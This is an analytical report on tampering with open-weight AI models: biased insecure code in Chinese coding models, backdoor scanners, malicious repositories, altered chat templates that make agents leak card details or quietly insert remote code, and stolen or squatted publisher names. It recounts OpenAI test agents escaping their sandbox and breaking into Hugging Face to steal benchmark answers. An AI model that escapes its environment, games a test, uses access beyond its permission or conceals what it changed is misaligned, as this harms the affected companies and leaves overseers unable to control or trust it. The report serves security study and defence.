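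With no description, 19 per cent of the responses contained vulnerable code. When the customer was an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure was 27.2 per cent. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 per cent, but it is 43 per cent, or about eight percentage points. That is 68 vulnerable responses out of 250 instead of about 48. The Tibetan example also seems to be the most extreme of the 121 descriptions, and the most extreme of many noisy measurements usually overstates the true effect. CrowdStrike also reports that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a banned religious movement, led to significantly less secure code, which is harder to attribute to chance. But it doesn't publish the rates or say whether the grading model had information identifying the customer.

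CrowdStrike also asked for a complete web application for a Uyghur community. In the version it describes in detail, anyone could open the administrators' pages without logging in. When the request was repeated, every application had severe flaws, and 35 per cent stored passwords insecurely. Applications for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

A year later a similar result appeared for Qwen3-Coder, a coding model from Alibaba. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes an experiment by Hirundo, a company that modifies open-weight models to remove unwanted behaviour. Hirundo asked the 30-billion-parameter version to build the same web service repeatedly, changing only the phrase that identified the customer. The service let users sign up, log in and store a secret. Hirundo then ran each application and attacked it with ready-made exploits from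 BaxBench, a public benchmark, rather than asking another model to grade the code. This is a better measure than CrowdStrike's, because a successful attack is strong evidence that the code was vulnerable.

Luria's headline figures of 19, 28 and 27 per cent are relative increases. The underlying rates appear in an outside review, *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026):

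| Comparison | Applications built | Flaw | Rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| US defence contractor and Chinese defence contractor | 190 and 190 | An attack succeeded | 70% and 59% |
| Hong Kong democracy group and neutral customer | 190 and 380 | Any user could read everyone's secrets | Nearly half and about a third |
| US defence contractor and neutral customer, both with a request for secure code | 70 and 140 | An attack succeeded | 74% and 59% |

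The comparison between the two contractors is the most informative because the customers differ only in nationality. If nationality made no difference, a gap of 11 points or more between groups of this size would occur by chance about once in 40 experiments. This is decent but not overwhelming evidence, particularly because Hirundo made several comparisons. Hirundo also chose the task because it had shown the clearest gap in a small trial of 11 tasks, so the result may not apply to coding in general. As of 1 November, the review had found no independent replication and no response from Alibaba's Qwen team.

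According to Luria, the consulting firm Booz Allen tested four Chinese coding models, and the code from three of them had more vulnerabilities when the prompt named the US government as the customer. Qwen3-Coder had the largest increase, 130 per cent. Three groups using different methods have now found effects in the same direction, so the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

### Innocent explanations and evidence of intent

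Very large numbers of people use DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Coder without knowing about this behaviour. Whether either model is a confirmed case of tampering therefore depends almost entirely on whether its developer meant it to write the weaker code.

CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained its model to write insecure code. Its preferred explanation is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow behaviour changes its behaviour elsewhere. Chinese law requires public AI services to respect "core socialist values". If DeepSeek trained R1 to respond negatively to Falun Gong or Uyghur activism, the model may have learned a general negative response to those subjects that also lowers the quality of its code. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* groups the finding with other apparent effects of political training, including DeepSeek's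 unusually favourable ratings of Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin.

The model's refusals make this explanation more plausible. R1 declined to write code for Falun Gong 45 per cent of the time. In some of these cases it planned the task in detail in its reasoning, then gave a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike ran the raw model without the filters on DeepSeek's service, so the refusals came from the model itself. They are good evidence of political training, which is all the innocent explanation requires.

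Others are quicker to suspect intent. *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025) is a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, but it relies on a study in which CrowdStrike reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Luria describes the earlier findings as "early evidence of backdoors" and compares the models to sleeper agents, models that behave normally until a trigger appears. But an attacker chooses a backdoor's trigger, and Hirundo acknowledges in its appendix that the study can't determine whether anyone put the gap there on purpose.

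Hirundo also tried to remove the behaviour by training Qwen3-Coder further to eliminate its political alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Afterwards, the three gaps in the table were no longer statistically significant. There was already little doubt that the vulnerability was in the weights, since the researchers ran the model on their own machines and the behaviour had few other possible sources, but Luria presents this result as the first proof. The result also suggests that the weaker code and the political alignment are connected. If Alibaba had planted the coding flaw separately, there would be no particular reason for it to disappear along with the censorship. This only moderately favours the innocent explanation, because groups of 190 applications are too small to show that a gap has vanished completely, and in other comparisons the modified model still wrote weaker code for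 the US contractor than for a neutral customer. Hirundo suggests that the remaining effect depends on the type of organisation rather than its country.

Deliberate backdoors in experiments also look different. Mada's altered models inserted the planted line into every piece of kernel code and no other code. Qwen3-Coder produced an application that attackers could break into 59 per cent of the time for the Chinese contractor and 70 per cent for the American one. Uren (2026) points out in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West* that anyone using the model would need other safeguards even in the best case. A saboteur would gain little from making already poor code slightly worse. But a small statistical bias is much easier to deny than a reliable backdoor, so a patient intelligence service might prefer it.

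More measurements of the same kind won't settle the question of intent, however large the samples. These kinds of evidence could:

- Internal documents or testimony from people who trained the model.
- Training data that pairs particular customers with deliberately flawed code.
- A distinctive flaw that recurs in code for the targeted customers, especially if attackers later exploit it.
- Checkpoints from successive stages of training, which could show whether the gap appeared after political training or after some other step that has no obvious innocent purpose.

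Researchers outside the companies could also run the same tests on American and European models, using groups that those models' developers treat as sensitive. If those models show similar gaps, the Chinese results will look much more like a general side effect of training. CrowdStrike compared R1 with models from many other developers. It reports that the Western models almost never refused to write code for Falun Gong, but it published no figures on how each customer description affected the security of those models' code.

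### Finding 5 of the House report

The findings on insecure code reached the US Congress in November 2026, when the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*. The report followed a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Its fifth finding is that the risks are increasing as the models become more capable, while their behaviour and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

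Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the finding cites independent researchers who discovered that some Chinese models write less secure code when prompts refer to politically sensitive topics. The finding therefore summarises existing research and does not add a new experiment to those of CrowdStrike and Hirundo. It also covers a model from the Chinese company Zhipu that can build complete cyberattacks by itself. Someone reduced that model's refusal rate from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent for an estimated $4,400. This is a serious danger, but it comes from people misusing a capable model, not from a model deceiving its users. The committees' foreword gives a similar example, in which an attacker used a DeepSeek model to break into South Korean banks.

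Finding 5 is carefully worded and contains no allegation that a Chinese developer planted a backdoor. However, the report has a classified annex, and Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, notes that the committees drew on classified briefings. They may have seen stronger evidence than they published, or they may equally have seen nothing relevant to tampering, so the annex is not a good reason to think tampering much more or less likely.

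### How much the absence of cases shows

The lack of a confirmed case is evidence that tampered checkpoints are not in circulation, but how strong it is depends on how likely someone would have been to expose them. Let *p* be the probability, before considering the lack of cases, that at least one hostile tampered checkpoint is circulating. Let *e* be the probability that someone would have exposed it by now if so. If there are no false exposures, the probability after taking the silence into account is

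*p*(1 − *e*) / (*p*(1 − *e*) + 1 − *p*).

Suppose *p* is 50 per cent. If the chance of exposure was 10 per cent, the lack of a confirmed case lowers the estimate only to about 47 per cent, but if it was 80 per cent, the estimate falls to about 17 per cent. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured either one.

The lack of confirmed cases is stronger evidence against widespread tampering than against a handful of carefully targeted cases. If each tampered checkpoint independently had a 10 per cent chance of exposure, a single one would escape 90 per cent of the time. The chance that all of them escaped would be 12 per cent with 20 in circulation, and about half of one per cent with 50. Even if detection is poor, then, the lack of confirmed cases makes widespread tampering unlikely, as long as the attackers aren't all using the same undetectable method.

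Current detection tools give some idea of how low the chance of discovering a tampered checkpoint might be. In February 2026 Microsoft published research on a scanner it had developed for open-weight language models, separate from Tanveer's, that doesn't require the trigger in advance. The scanner feeds the model special markers from its chat template. Because models tend to memorise parts of their training data, a backdoored model often responds with fragments of the examples an attacker used to plant the backdoor, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner then picks out suspicious strings and tests how the model reacts to each one.

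A trigger leaves measurable signs inside the model. The model's attention focuses on the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and its output varies much less because the trigger steers it towards a fixed response. Microsoft also found that a damaged or partial trigger often works, and that in some models a single piece is enough. This makes the scanner's search easier, but it also makes ordinary users somewhat more likely to set off a backdoor by accident than an attacker might expect.

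Microsoft reports that the scanner is effective and has few false positives on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Its researchers planted the backdoors in those models, so the test didn't measure how many hub models are backdoored. DeepSeek-R1 is almost 50 times larger than the largest model tested. The scanner also works best when a trigger leads to one fixed response. Microsoft says open-ended outputs such as insecure code are harder for it, so a sabotaged coding model is among the cases it is most likely to miss. Microsoft presented this research only ten months ago, so the scanner could have done little to expose tampered models before 2026.

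If it did recover planted examples from a suspect model, they would also help determine intent. Examples that paired American defence contractors with broken login code would be very hard to explain as a side effect of political training.

Even without a reliable scanner, people can find a backdoor through its effects. An attacker who tampers with a model presumably wants something to happen, and companies investigate when they lose money or data. Some of those investigations should lead back to the weights. The engineer who found the xz-utils backdoor wasn't looking for one, but had noticed that logins had become slightly slow. If tampered models were causing substantial damage, somebody would probably have traced at least one case by now.

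This argument is strongest for backdoors that make an agent do something conspicuous, such as running a command that sends files to a stranger. An investigator may be able to tell from the agent's logs that the command came from the model, and can then run the model again with the same input to see whether it repeats the action. If it does, the remaining possible causes are the weights and the text given to the model.

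It is much weaker for flawed code. An investigator who finds a missing login check in a hacked application will probably conclude that a programmer or an AI made a mistake, because both often make that one. Tracing the flaw to the weights would require a record of which model wrote the code, a copy of that exact version, and enough repeated tests to distinguish a bias of about ten percentage points from chance. CrowdStrike and Hirundo already knew what to look for and still needed hundreds of responses per customer to detect such a bias.

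## Attacks that use the code and text shipped with a model

Attackers have achieved more with the code and text shipped with a model than with its weights. Malicious code in model repositories has very probably run on some victims' machines. In November 2026, a researcher found altered chat templates on Hugging Face that two accounts had published as real attacks. Both methods are easier than altering weights. Malicious code can give the attacker control of a computer, while an altered template gives the model hidden behaviour, much as a backdoor in the weights would.

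### Why attackers use code that runs on loading

An attacker who hides a program in a model repository doesn't need to know anything about machine learning. The program can be any password stealer or cryptocurrency miner, and the model only gives people a reason to download it. The repository doesn't need to contain a working model, and in several of the cases below it didn't.

The program also starts as soon as the victim loads the model. Many of these programs open a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine through which the attacker can type commands. The attacker can then search the machine and decide what to steal. Someone who tampers with weights usually has to choose the harmful behaviour before publishing the model, and may never learn whether it worked.

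The attacker's main obstacle is getting the victim's software to execute the program. PyTorch 2.6 and later versions open pickle files in restricted mode by default, as ThreatRoundup notes. Transformers runs a repository's Python files only with the user's permission. The attacker therefore needs victims who use older software, give permission without reading the code, or have loading software with a flaw.

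### From probes to attacks with victims

According to The Next Web (2026), Hugging Face has known about malicious models since at least 2024, when the security companies JFrog and ReversingLabs each found some. Protect AI has since scanned more than four million models on the hub and reported about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them, or 1.3 per cent. A suspicious function call isn't necessarily an attack, so this figure is a poor guide to how many attackers there are. The security company Rapid7 describes pickle files on Hugging Face that install remote access trojans, which are programs for controlling someone else's computer. Whoever made those files probably meant to use them, but finding them on the hub doesn't show that anyone opened them.

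The best-known early case, nullifAI, was probably a test. In February 2025 ReversingLabs found two pickle files on Hugging Face that opened a reverse shell to a fixed address. Both files were damaged, but Python carries out a pickle file's instructions in order, so the malicious code ran before Python reached the damage. Picklescan, which Hugging Face used to check such files, didn't flag them. ReversingLabs criticises the tool for relying on a list of dangerous functions, because researchers at another company had already found functions outside the list that could run code. The *nullifAI* entry in CNCF's catalogue of supply chain compromises records that Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours of the disclosure and that Picklescan's developers improved the tool. ReversingLabs' co-founder said the files appeared to be a "proof of concept" rather than an active threat.

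A fake model from March 2026 looks like another test. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository whose configuration file matched a small version of Qwen2, a language model from Alibaba. A real model of that size would need roughly 300 megabytes of weights, but the repository's only model file was 10.2 kilobytes and contained a reverse shell. The file used an old PyTorch format that Hugging Face's scanners couldn't read, and each scanner either reported no issue or hadn't finished. The model had 108 downloads in the three days before its discoverers reported it.

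The report identifies no victim, and some of the downloads may have been the uploader's own. The uploader's organisation had "Testing" in its name, and the 12 changes over two days suggest someone was still working on the attack. PyTorch's restricted mode should have blocked the file on an up-to-date machine.

A cryptomining campaign that Pluto Security reported in October 2026 provides much better evidence of victims. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on Pluto's findings, describes 31 repositories from seven accounts. The repositories imitated small Qwen2 models that people use for testing, and the attacker targeted servers with graphics processors. If the server's owner allowed custom code, a malicious program ran before any model loaded. The most popular repository contained no model, only a script that installed a miner, disguised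 it as a system process and removed any rival miners. Some versions also opened a reverse shell.

That repository had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, out of more than 32,000 for the whole campaign. Pluto warns that downloads aren't infections. Attackers can also inflate the count, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that someone may have done so for a fake OpenAI model in May. Pluto also saw nine machines, apparently in one cluster, start mining at the same moment, which is stronger evidence of infection. They stopped about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator stepped in. The attacker's main wallet had also received about $5,000. Nine machines and $5,000 are small numbers beside 32,000 downloads, so most downloads probably didn't lead to lasting infections.

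The hub's scanners missed this campaign too, because they looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, not for harmful behaviour in Python code. Takedowns were only a small setback for the attacker. Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the first accounts, but 19 more repositories appeared within days.

The credential stealer that JFrog found on 24 November should be grouped with the tests. JFrog is highly confident that ARTEX, an AI agent for hacking, built and uploaded it while running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent. ThreatRoundup reports that the first fake model had three ways to run its code: Python files, pickle files and a chat template that tried to break out of the program that processes it. The code collected passwords and keys and saved them to a repository on Hugging Face, so the traffic would have looked like ordinary use of the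 hub.

Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent triggered the program while testing it and published its own API key and database password. The second model searched for the files and settings of what seems to be a particular model-serving system, which suggests that the operator had a specific target. JFrog found no data stolen from anyone else. The attempt was clumsy, but an agent that can write, publish and revise an attack within hours makes repeated attempts easy.

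### Why safe file formats don't close this route

Safetensors removes the danger from the weights file, but a repository contains other files, and the software that loads them can have flaws. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, July 2026) described several flaws in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. The library is supposed to run a repository's custom code only with permission, but it checked for such code in one step and loaded it in a later step that recognised it differently.

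In one version of the attack, the attacker added a Python file that the check missed and the loader executed. The user saw no request for permission and got a working image generator. The attack would have worked just as well if every weight in the repository had been in a safetensors file, because it didn't depend on how the weights were stored.

Another version depended on timing. The library downloaded and checked the configuration file, then downloaded the rest of the repository about 0.3 seconds later. Someone who controlled a popular repository could briefly switch to a malicious version and then switch back, and anyone whose download was between the two steps would run the attacker's code. If *N* people start new downloads at random times over the 86,400 seconds in a day, each switch would affect *N* × 0.3 / 86,400 of them on average. With 100,000 new downloads a day (an invented figure),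 that is one victim for about every three switches. The main difficulty is getting control of a repository that popular.

Zaban and Shani mention no real attacks that used these flaws, and Hugging Face had released a corrected version of diffusers almost three months before they published. They stress that people download the library about seven million times a month, but a user is at risk only when an old version loads a malicious repository. Pluto Security had disclosed in June that a similar flaw in the more popular Transformers library let a model's configuration file run code even when the user had refused permission, according to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026).

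Two such disclosures in two months suggest that researchers will find more. Each flaw can expose many people, but a single library update protects users against every malicious repository that exploits the flaw, while no comparable update exists for backdoors in weights.

### What altered chat templates can do

Malicious code harms the computer without changing the model's behaviour. An altered chat template is more like weight-level tampering because it changes what the model writes. In a study first published in February 2026, Fogel and colleagues altered the templates of 18 models from seven families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, without changing the weights.

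In one experiment the trigger was the phrase "please answer precisely". When it appeared, the altered template told the model to give plausible but wrong answers. Fogel and colleagues asked each model 500 factual questions with each combination of template and trigger. These are some of the results for accuracy:

| Model | Original template, no trigger | Altered template, with trigger |
|---|---|---|
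| Llama-3.2-1B | 71.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.0% | 67.6% |
| Average of all 18 | 89.6% | 14.8% |

Neither the trigger nor the altered template had much effect without the other. Many of the wrong answers were hard to spot. For example, one model said Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become a doctor, but the right answer was a priest.

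Larger models generally obeyed the hidden instruction more reliably. Among the Qwen2.5 models, accuracy with the trigger present fell from 17.2 per cent at 3 billion parameters to 2.0 per cent at 72 billion. Fogel and colleagues suggest that models that follow instructions well are easier to exploit, though they don't claim to have shown a causal link. If they are right, this attack will become more reliable as open-weight models improve.

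In another experiment, the template contained an instruction to include a web address of the attacker's choice whenever the user asked for references. The models included the link in 90 per cent of responses when it was meant to be visible, 81 per cent when it was meant to be hidden in a comment that a reader wouldn't normally see, and 67 per cent when it had to be encoded. The paper's headline figure of more than 80 per cent describes the first two versions. No model produced the link without the trigger.

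Fogel and colleagues also repeated their tests on three of the 18 models using four programs for running models, including llama.cpp and Ollama. The success rates differed by less than 5 per cent on average. This result is believable even with so few models, because all four programs process the template before the model receives any text.

Unlike most experiments on altered weights, the experiments with agents ended in completed actions. Fogel and colleagues gave a shopping agent a test credit card and asked it to buy two items. In all four trials, the agent sent the card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as normal. In three other trials that never reached a checkout, it sent nothing. They gave a coding agent a different template, triggered by the phrase "make it production ready". In five trials, it added a line to a web application that loaded code from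 the researchers' server and didn't mention the line in its summary.

A few trials of each kind show that the attack can work, but not how often it would. AgentDojo gives a better estimate of the success rate. This benchmark measures whether agents doing tasks such as banking and travel booking carry out an attacker's instructions. The altered templates succeeded in 61 per cent of cases with one model, 69 per cent with another and 19 per cent with a third.

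Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face, and its scanners didn't flag any of them. When the researchers reported the problem in June 2025, Hugging Face replied that it wasn't a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally, replied that users are responsible for the models they download.

### The first altered templates on the hub

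Nobody seemed to be using this method at the start of 2026. For *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson collected data on about 156,000 GGUF models on Hugging Face in January. Hodgkinson inspected the roughly 50 templates that remained after removing duplicates, found nothing malicious, and called the attack "plausible but currently unexploited". The search may have been too coarse to rule the attack out, because Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates on Hugging Face three months later.

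On 26 November, Düzgün found five malicious models in a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. All five were GGUF models, and they came from two accounts. Their 2,428 downloads were split between two quite different campaigns, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

An account called Mir2k published two "uncensored" models, which had 1,946 downloads. The uploader had attached a Windows trojan to the end of each file, after the weights, in a part that the software running the model does not read. The trojan can steal passwords, record keystrokes and the webcam, and mine cryptocurrency, but only once someone starts it. The templates were clean at first, but on 26 November the uploader replaced them with versions that make the model begin every answer with a command. If the user pastes the command into PowerShell, a Windows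 command-line tool, it extracts the trojan from the model file and starts it.

Mir2k's download count overstates the reach of the working attack, because anyone who downloaded a model before 26 November received the trojan without the template that gets people to start it. The models were uploaded on 22 and 24 November, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026), and the count ended on 27 November.

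The other account, timdedid, published three identical small models that had 482 downloads between them. When the user types "What is", their template adds a false instruction telling a coding agent to download and run a script. The instruction is harmless unless the user has connected the model to an agent that can run commands. Düzgün couldn't recover the program the script was supposed to install, so nobody knows what the attacker wanted from users' machines.

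Five malicious models among more than three million is a very low rate, but the scan had several blind spots:

- It read 572,184 templates without running them, and Fogel and colleagues point out that an attacker can disguise a trigger or split up the suspicious logic.
- It recorded the hub at one moment. A day earlier Mir2k's templates would have looked clean, although the trojans at the end of the files might still have given the models away.
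- It couldn't include private repositories, other hubs, or models that Hugging Face had already removed. Faisal reports that a copy of one timdedid model stayed on Ollama's hub after Hugging Face disabled the originals.
- It counted malicious GGUF models, so it isn't a count of everything harmful on Hugging Face.
- It didn't test the weights. Düzgün's tool can turn an infected GGUF file into a clean one, but it leaves the weights exactly as they were, so a backdoor in them would survive.

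One researcher with the right tool could check the templates on the largest hub, but nobody can yet do the same for weights. The record of five models with altered templates and none with maliciously altered weights therefore reflects this difference in detection as well as any difference in how often attackers use each method.

### How templates compare with weights

| | Altered template | Altered weights |
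|---|---|---|
| Skill | Editing a short script | Training or editing a model, perhaps with an AI agent's help |
| Cost | Almost nothing | About $10 to $30 in the cheaper experiments |
| Visibility | Readable by anyone who looks | Numbers that a person can't interpret |
| Removal | Replace the template | Replace the model and anything built from it |
| Range of behaviour | What the model will do when told | Also things the model would refuse or fail to do when told |

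Fogel and colleagues count low cost among the advantages of templates over poisoned training. The saving is trivial, since $30 would deter few attackers. Reliability is a bigger advantage. Several of Tanveer's attempts to plant even a marker word in the weights failed, and planting whole tool requests was harder still. A template can contain the exact command the attacker wants, and the model only has to copy it. The attacker can also change the command later without retraining, as Mir2k's uploader did.

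Templates are easier to inspect, but Pillar Security warned in July 2025 that an attacker can make a model's page show a clean template while the downloaded file contains a different one. The reliable check is to extract the template from the file and compare it with the original developer's version. Many companies customise their templates for good reasons, so a difference doesn't prove an attack, and someone has to read the lines that differ.

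The model's output may also reveal the instruction hidden in the template. In the AgentDojo tests, one of the models wrote out its reasoning before acting, and in every successful attack that reasoning included a reference to the hidden instruction. A user who read it would have had a good chance of noticing. Behaviour that comes from training doesn't need an instruction in the text, so the reasoning may contain no such clue.

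Removing an altered template takes minutes, because most programs for running models let the user supply a different one at launch. A company can therefore keep the model, although removing the template doesn't undo the theft of a password. A company that discovers a backdoor in the weights would have to replace the model, and probably any versions trained from it, because backdoors can survive further training.

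### What an attacker gains from altering the weights

The clearest advantage of a backdoor in the weights is that it survives when someone replaces the chat template. Companies that offer a model to customers often write their own template, and developers who train a model further may do the same. Some models, such as the image checkers that Dabholkar and colleagues tampered with, have no chat template to alter. To get a prohibited picture past one of these checkers, an attacker would have to change the weights or the surrounding software.

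Altered weights can also respond to subtler triggers than a template, which can search a conversation for particular words but can't identify its topic. Mada's altered models recognised Linux kernel code in files not used in training, which a list of words would do less reliably.

An attacker could partly get around this by having the template add a permanent instruction, such as to insert a certain line whenever the code belongs to the kernel, and leaving the model to recognise kernel code. But the instruction would be in every conversation, so anyone who logged the full text the model receives could find it at any time. The template would no longer produce exactly the same text as the original when the trigger is absent, which is one of the properties that Fogel and colleagues emphasise.

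An instruction also works only if the model can follow it and doesn't refuse. Qwen3-4B still answered two thirds of the factual questions correctly when the template instructed it not to, and a model with strong safety training may refuse a hidden request to do something plainly harmful. Training can remove that resistance, as the BadEngram experiment did when it made a model stop refusing after a chosen phrase. This advantage matters less for models that rarely refuse, and both campaigns Düzgün found used models advertised as uncensored.

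Finally, deliberate tampering is easier to deny when it is in the weights than when it is in a template. A malicious template contains an instruction that is evidence of intent, but a tendency in the weights to write slightly worse code for some customers could be an accident of training, as the arguments over DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Coder show.

The advantages of altered weights would not have helped Mir2k's uploader much, because a person who pastes an unexplained command into PowerShell is unlikely to have compared the template with the original. They matter mostly against organisations that read the code they run and write their own templates. Such organisations are also less likely to download a model from an unknown account, so an attacker would first need a name they trust.

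## Attacks that use stolen credentials and borrowed names

An attacker who wants to put a harmful model under a trusted name can steal the publisher's access token, register a name that the publisher has given up, imitate the publisher's name, or break into the hub itself. These methods differ in what the attacker can change and who could notice.

| Method | What the attacker can change | Who might notice |
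|---|---|---|
| Stealing a token | Any model the token can write to, including ones already in wide use | The publisher, if it checks its upload history |
| Registering an abandoned name | What people receive when they ask for the old name, but not the original files | Users, if the old name stopped working for a while |
| Imitating a name | Only the attacker's own uploads | The imitated company, or a user who reads the name carefully |
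| Breaking into the hub | Possibly any model, depending on which systems the intruder reaches | The hub's security staff |

### Stolen access tokens

People sometimes leave access tokens in code they publish. Lanyado (2023), in *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*, describes searching GitHub and Hugging Face for strings in the format of a Hugging Face token. Lanyado then used Hugging Face's API to check which tokens still worked and what each one allowed.

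The search found 1,681 working tokens, which gave some kind of access to 723 organisations. Of these tokens, 655 could write as well as read, and 77, fewer than 5 per cent of the total, could write to an organisation's repositories. Those 77 included tokens for the developers of Llama 2, Bloom and Pythia, open-weight models with millions of downloads. Lanyado confirmed the write access by creating a repository called "test" in Meta's Llama account, and reports making no change to any existing model.

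An intruder who replaced a real model this way would leave an entry in its upload history under the name of a member of the organisation, so a colleague could easily mistake it for routine maintenance. Downloading a model is even harder to notice, and Lanyado could have downloaded more than ten thousand private models without uploading anything.

Meta, Google, Microsoft and others revoked their tokens on the day Lanyado told them. Hugging Face later abolished tokens that belonged to organisations rather than individuals, which makes misuse easier to trace, according to TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform*. But people still publish working tokens. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent found 14 of them in one public dataset, and OpenAI says they belonged to accounts with write access.

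### Abandoned publisher names

A model's address on Hugging Face is the publisher's name followed by the model's name. If a publisher deletes its account, anyone can register the name and put different files at the old address. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) distinguish two ways this can happen in *Model Namespace Reuse*.

If the publisher deletes its account, programs that request the model get an error. Somebody will probably notice and may switch to another model before an attacker registers the account name.

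If the publisher first transfers the model to a new owner, perhaps after a merger, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one. Programs that use the old address keep working, so their developers have no reason to update them. Once the old account is gone and an attacker registers its name, the redirection stops and those programs receive the attacker's model. No error occurs, and the new owner sees nothing wrong because its own copy hasn't changed.

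Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested the attack on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both services have a catalogue of models, many of them from Hugging Face. The researchers looked for catalogue entries whose publishers no longer existed, registered one abandoned name for each service, and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell under each name. When they deployed the models from the catalogues, they gained control of the machines that ran them. On Google's service the machine was an isolated container with limited access, while on Microsoft's they also gained the permissions of the customer's deployment.

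They also found thousands of open-source projects that refer to names anyone could claim, but report no real attack. Google now checks its catalogue every day and blocks models whose publisher has disappeared. The catalogues matter because a customer could have chosen a model from Google's own list and never visited Hugging Face. The isolation that contained the reverse shell would have done little against altered weights, because the customer would still have used the model's output.

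### Imitated names

Attackers can imitate an organisation without access to anyone's account. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes attackers who register a name that resembles a known organisation's, or the exact name if the organisation never registered it.

The best-documented recent case is a fake version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model, published under the name "Open-OSS". HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the fake model's page repeated OpenAI's description almost word for word. The main difference was an instruction to download the repository and run a script. On Windows, the script installed a program that stole browser passwords, Discord accounts and cryptocurrency wallets, and took screenshots. On other systems, the script failed silently.

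The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these figures almost certainly inflated. 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the model had names in one of two patterns that suggest a program generated them. The inflated figures were probably meant to attract real users, but HiddenLayer doesn't estimate how many ran the script. As with the Qwen2 cryptominer, the number could be a tiny fraction of the downloads.

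Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it on 7 May. HiddenLayer also found that another account had uploaded six repositories with a nearly identical script 13 days earlier, using the names of popular models, including Qwen and DeepSeek. An imitator who is caught therefore loses very little, since there is always another well-known model to copy. But imitation works only on people who are looking for a model, and it can't change what existing users receive from the real publisher.

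An attacker can get around that limit by impersonating a trusted bot. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes researchers who found a way to pose as the bot that converts models to safetensors on Hugging Face. The bot proposes changes to other people's repositories, and publishers are used to accepting them. An attacker posing as it could have gotten a publisher to approve a replacement for a real model.

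### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

Breaking into the hub could give an attacker the widest reach. In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, although they were not trying to spread anything. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the agents were its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. It had been testing them, with some safeguards turned off, on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well an agent can exploit software flaws. The agents escaped from the test environment and attacked Hugging Face to get the benchmark's answers.

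Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published five days before OpenAI's announcement, said that the intruder accessed some internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services. According to the summary of Hugging Face's later technical timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content accessed was five datasets that seemed connected to the benchmark.

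The agents got much further into Hugging Face's own systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 production machines that process datasets, downloaded four private code repositories, and collected credentials for Hugging Face's internal network and cloud accounts. They also used a Hugging Face signing key to forge a token, then used the token to download a private file from a user's account. They spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's infrastructure, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

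The agents could almost certainly have altered some published models, because they held the 14 exposed tokens, and anyone with such a token can replace the models that its owner is allowed to edit. They did use exposed tokens to create new repositories and upload datasets.

The companies' statements don't settle the question for the rest of the hub. Neither company says that the agents could write to the storage that holds everyone's models. But the agents could write to some of Hugging Face's source code, and a change there might eventually have affected what every user downloads. OpenAI reports that the agents modified one private repository and proposed the change for inclusion, which set off an automated test. Someone closed and deleted the proposal before it reached any release.

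noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* summarises the same episode differently, saying that a review found no unauthorised changes or branches in the source code. The two accounts are compatible if the review covered only what remained or went into use, which is how *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* words it.

Nobody has reported that the agents altered a published model. Hugging Face's assurance is a little weaker for models than for its software, though. It said it had verified its software packages as clean, which involved comparing them with their expected fingerprints, but it said only that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models. Checking every model would be a much bigger job, because the hub has more than two million of them and many legitimate updates every day.

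The agents left the models alone, but they were trying to get test answers, so this is weak evidence about what a hostile intruder would do. They did store an altered software image on OpenAI's network under the name of a trusted one, so that a machine in the test would run their code. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did. The agents substituted code rather than weights because they were trying to run commands.

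### How a stolen credential spreads without a model

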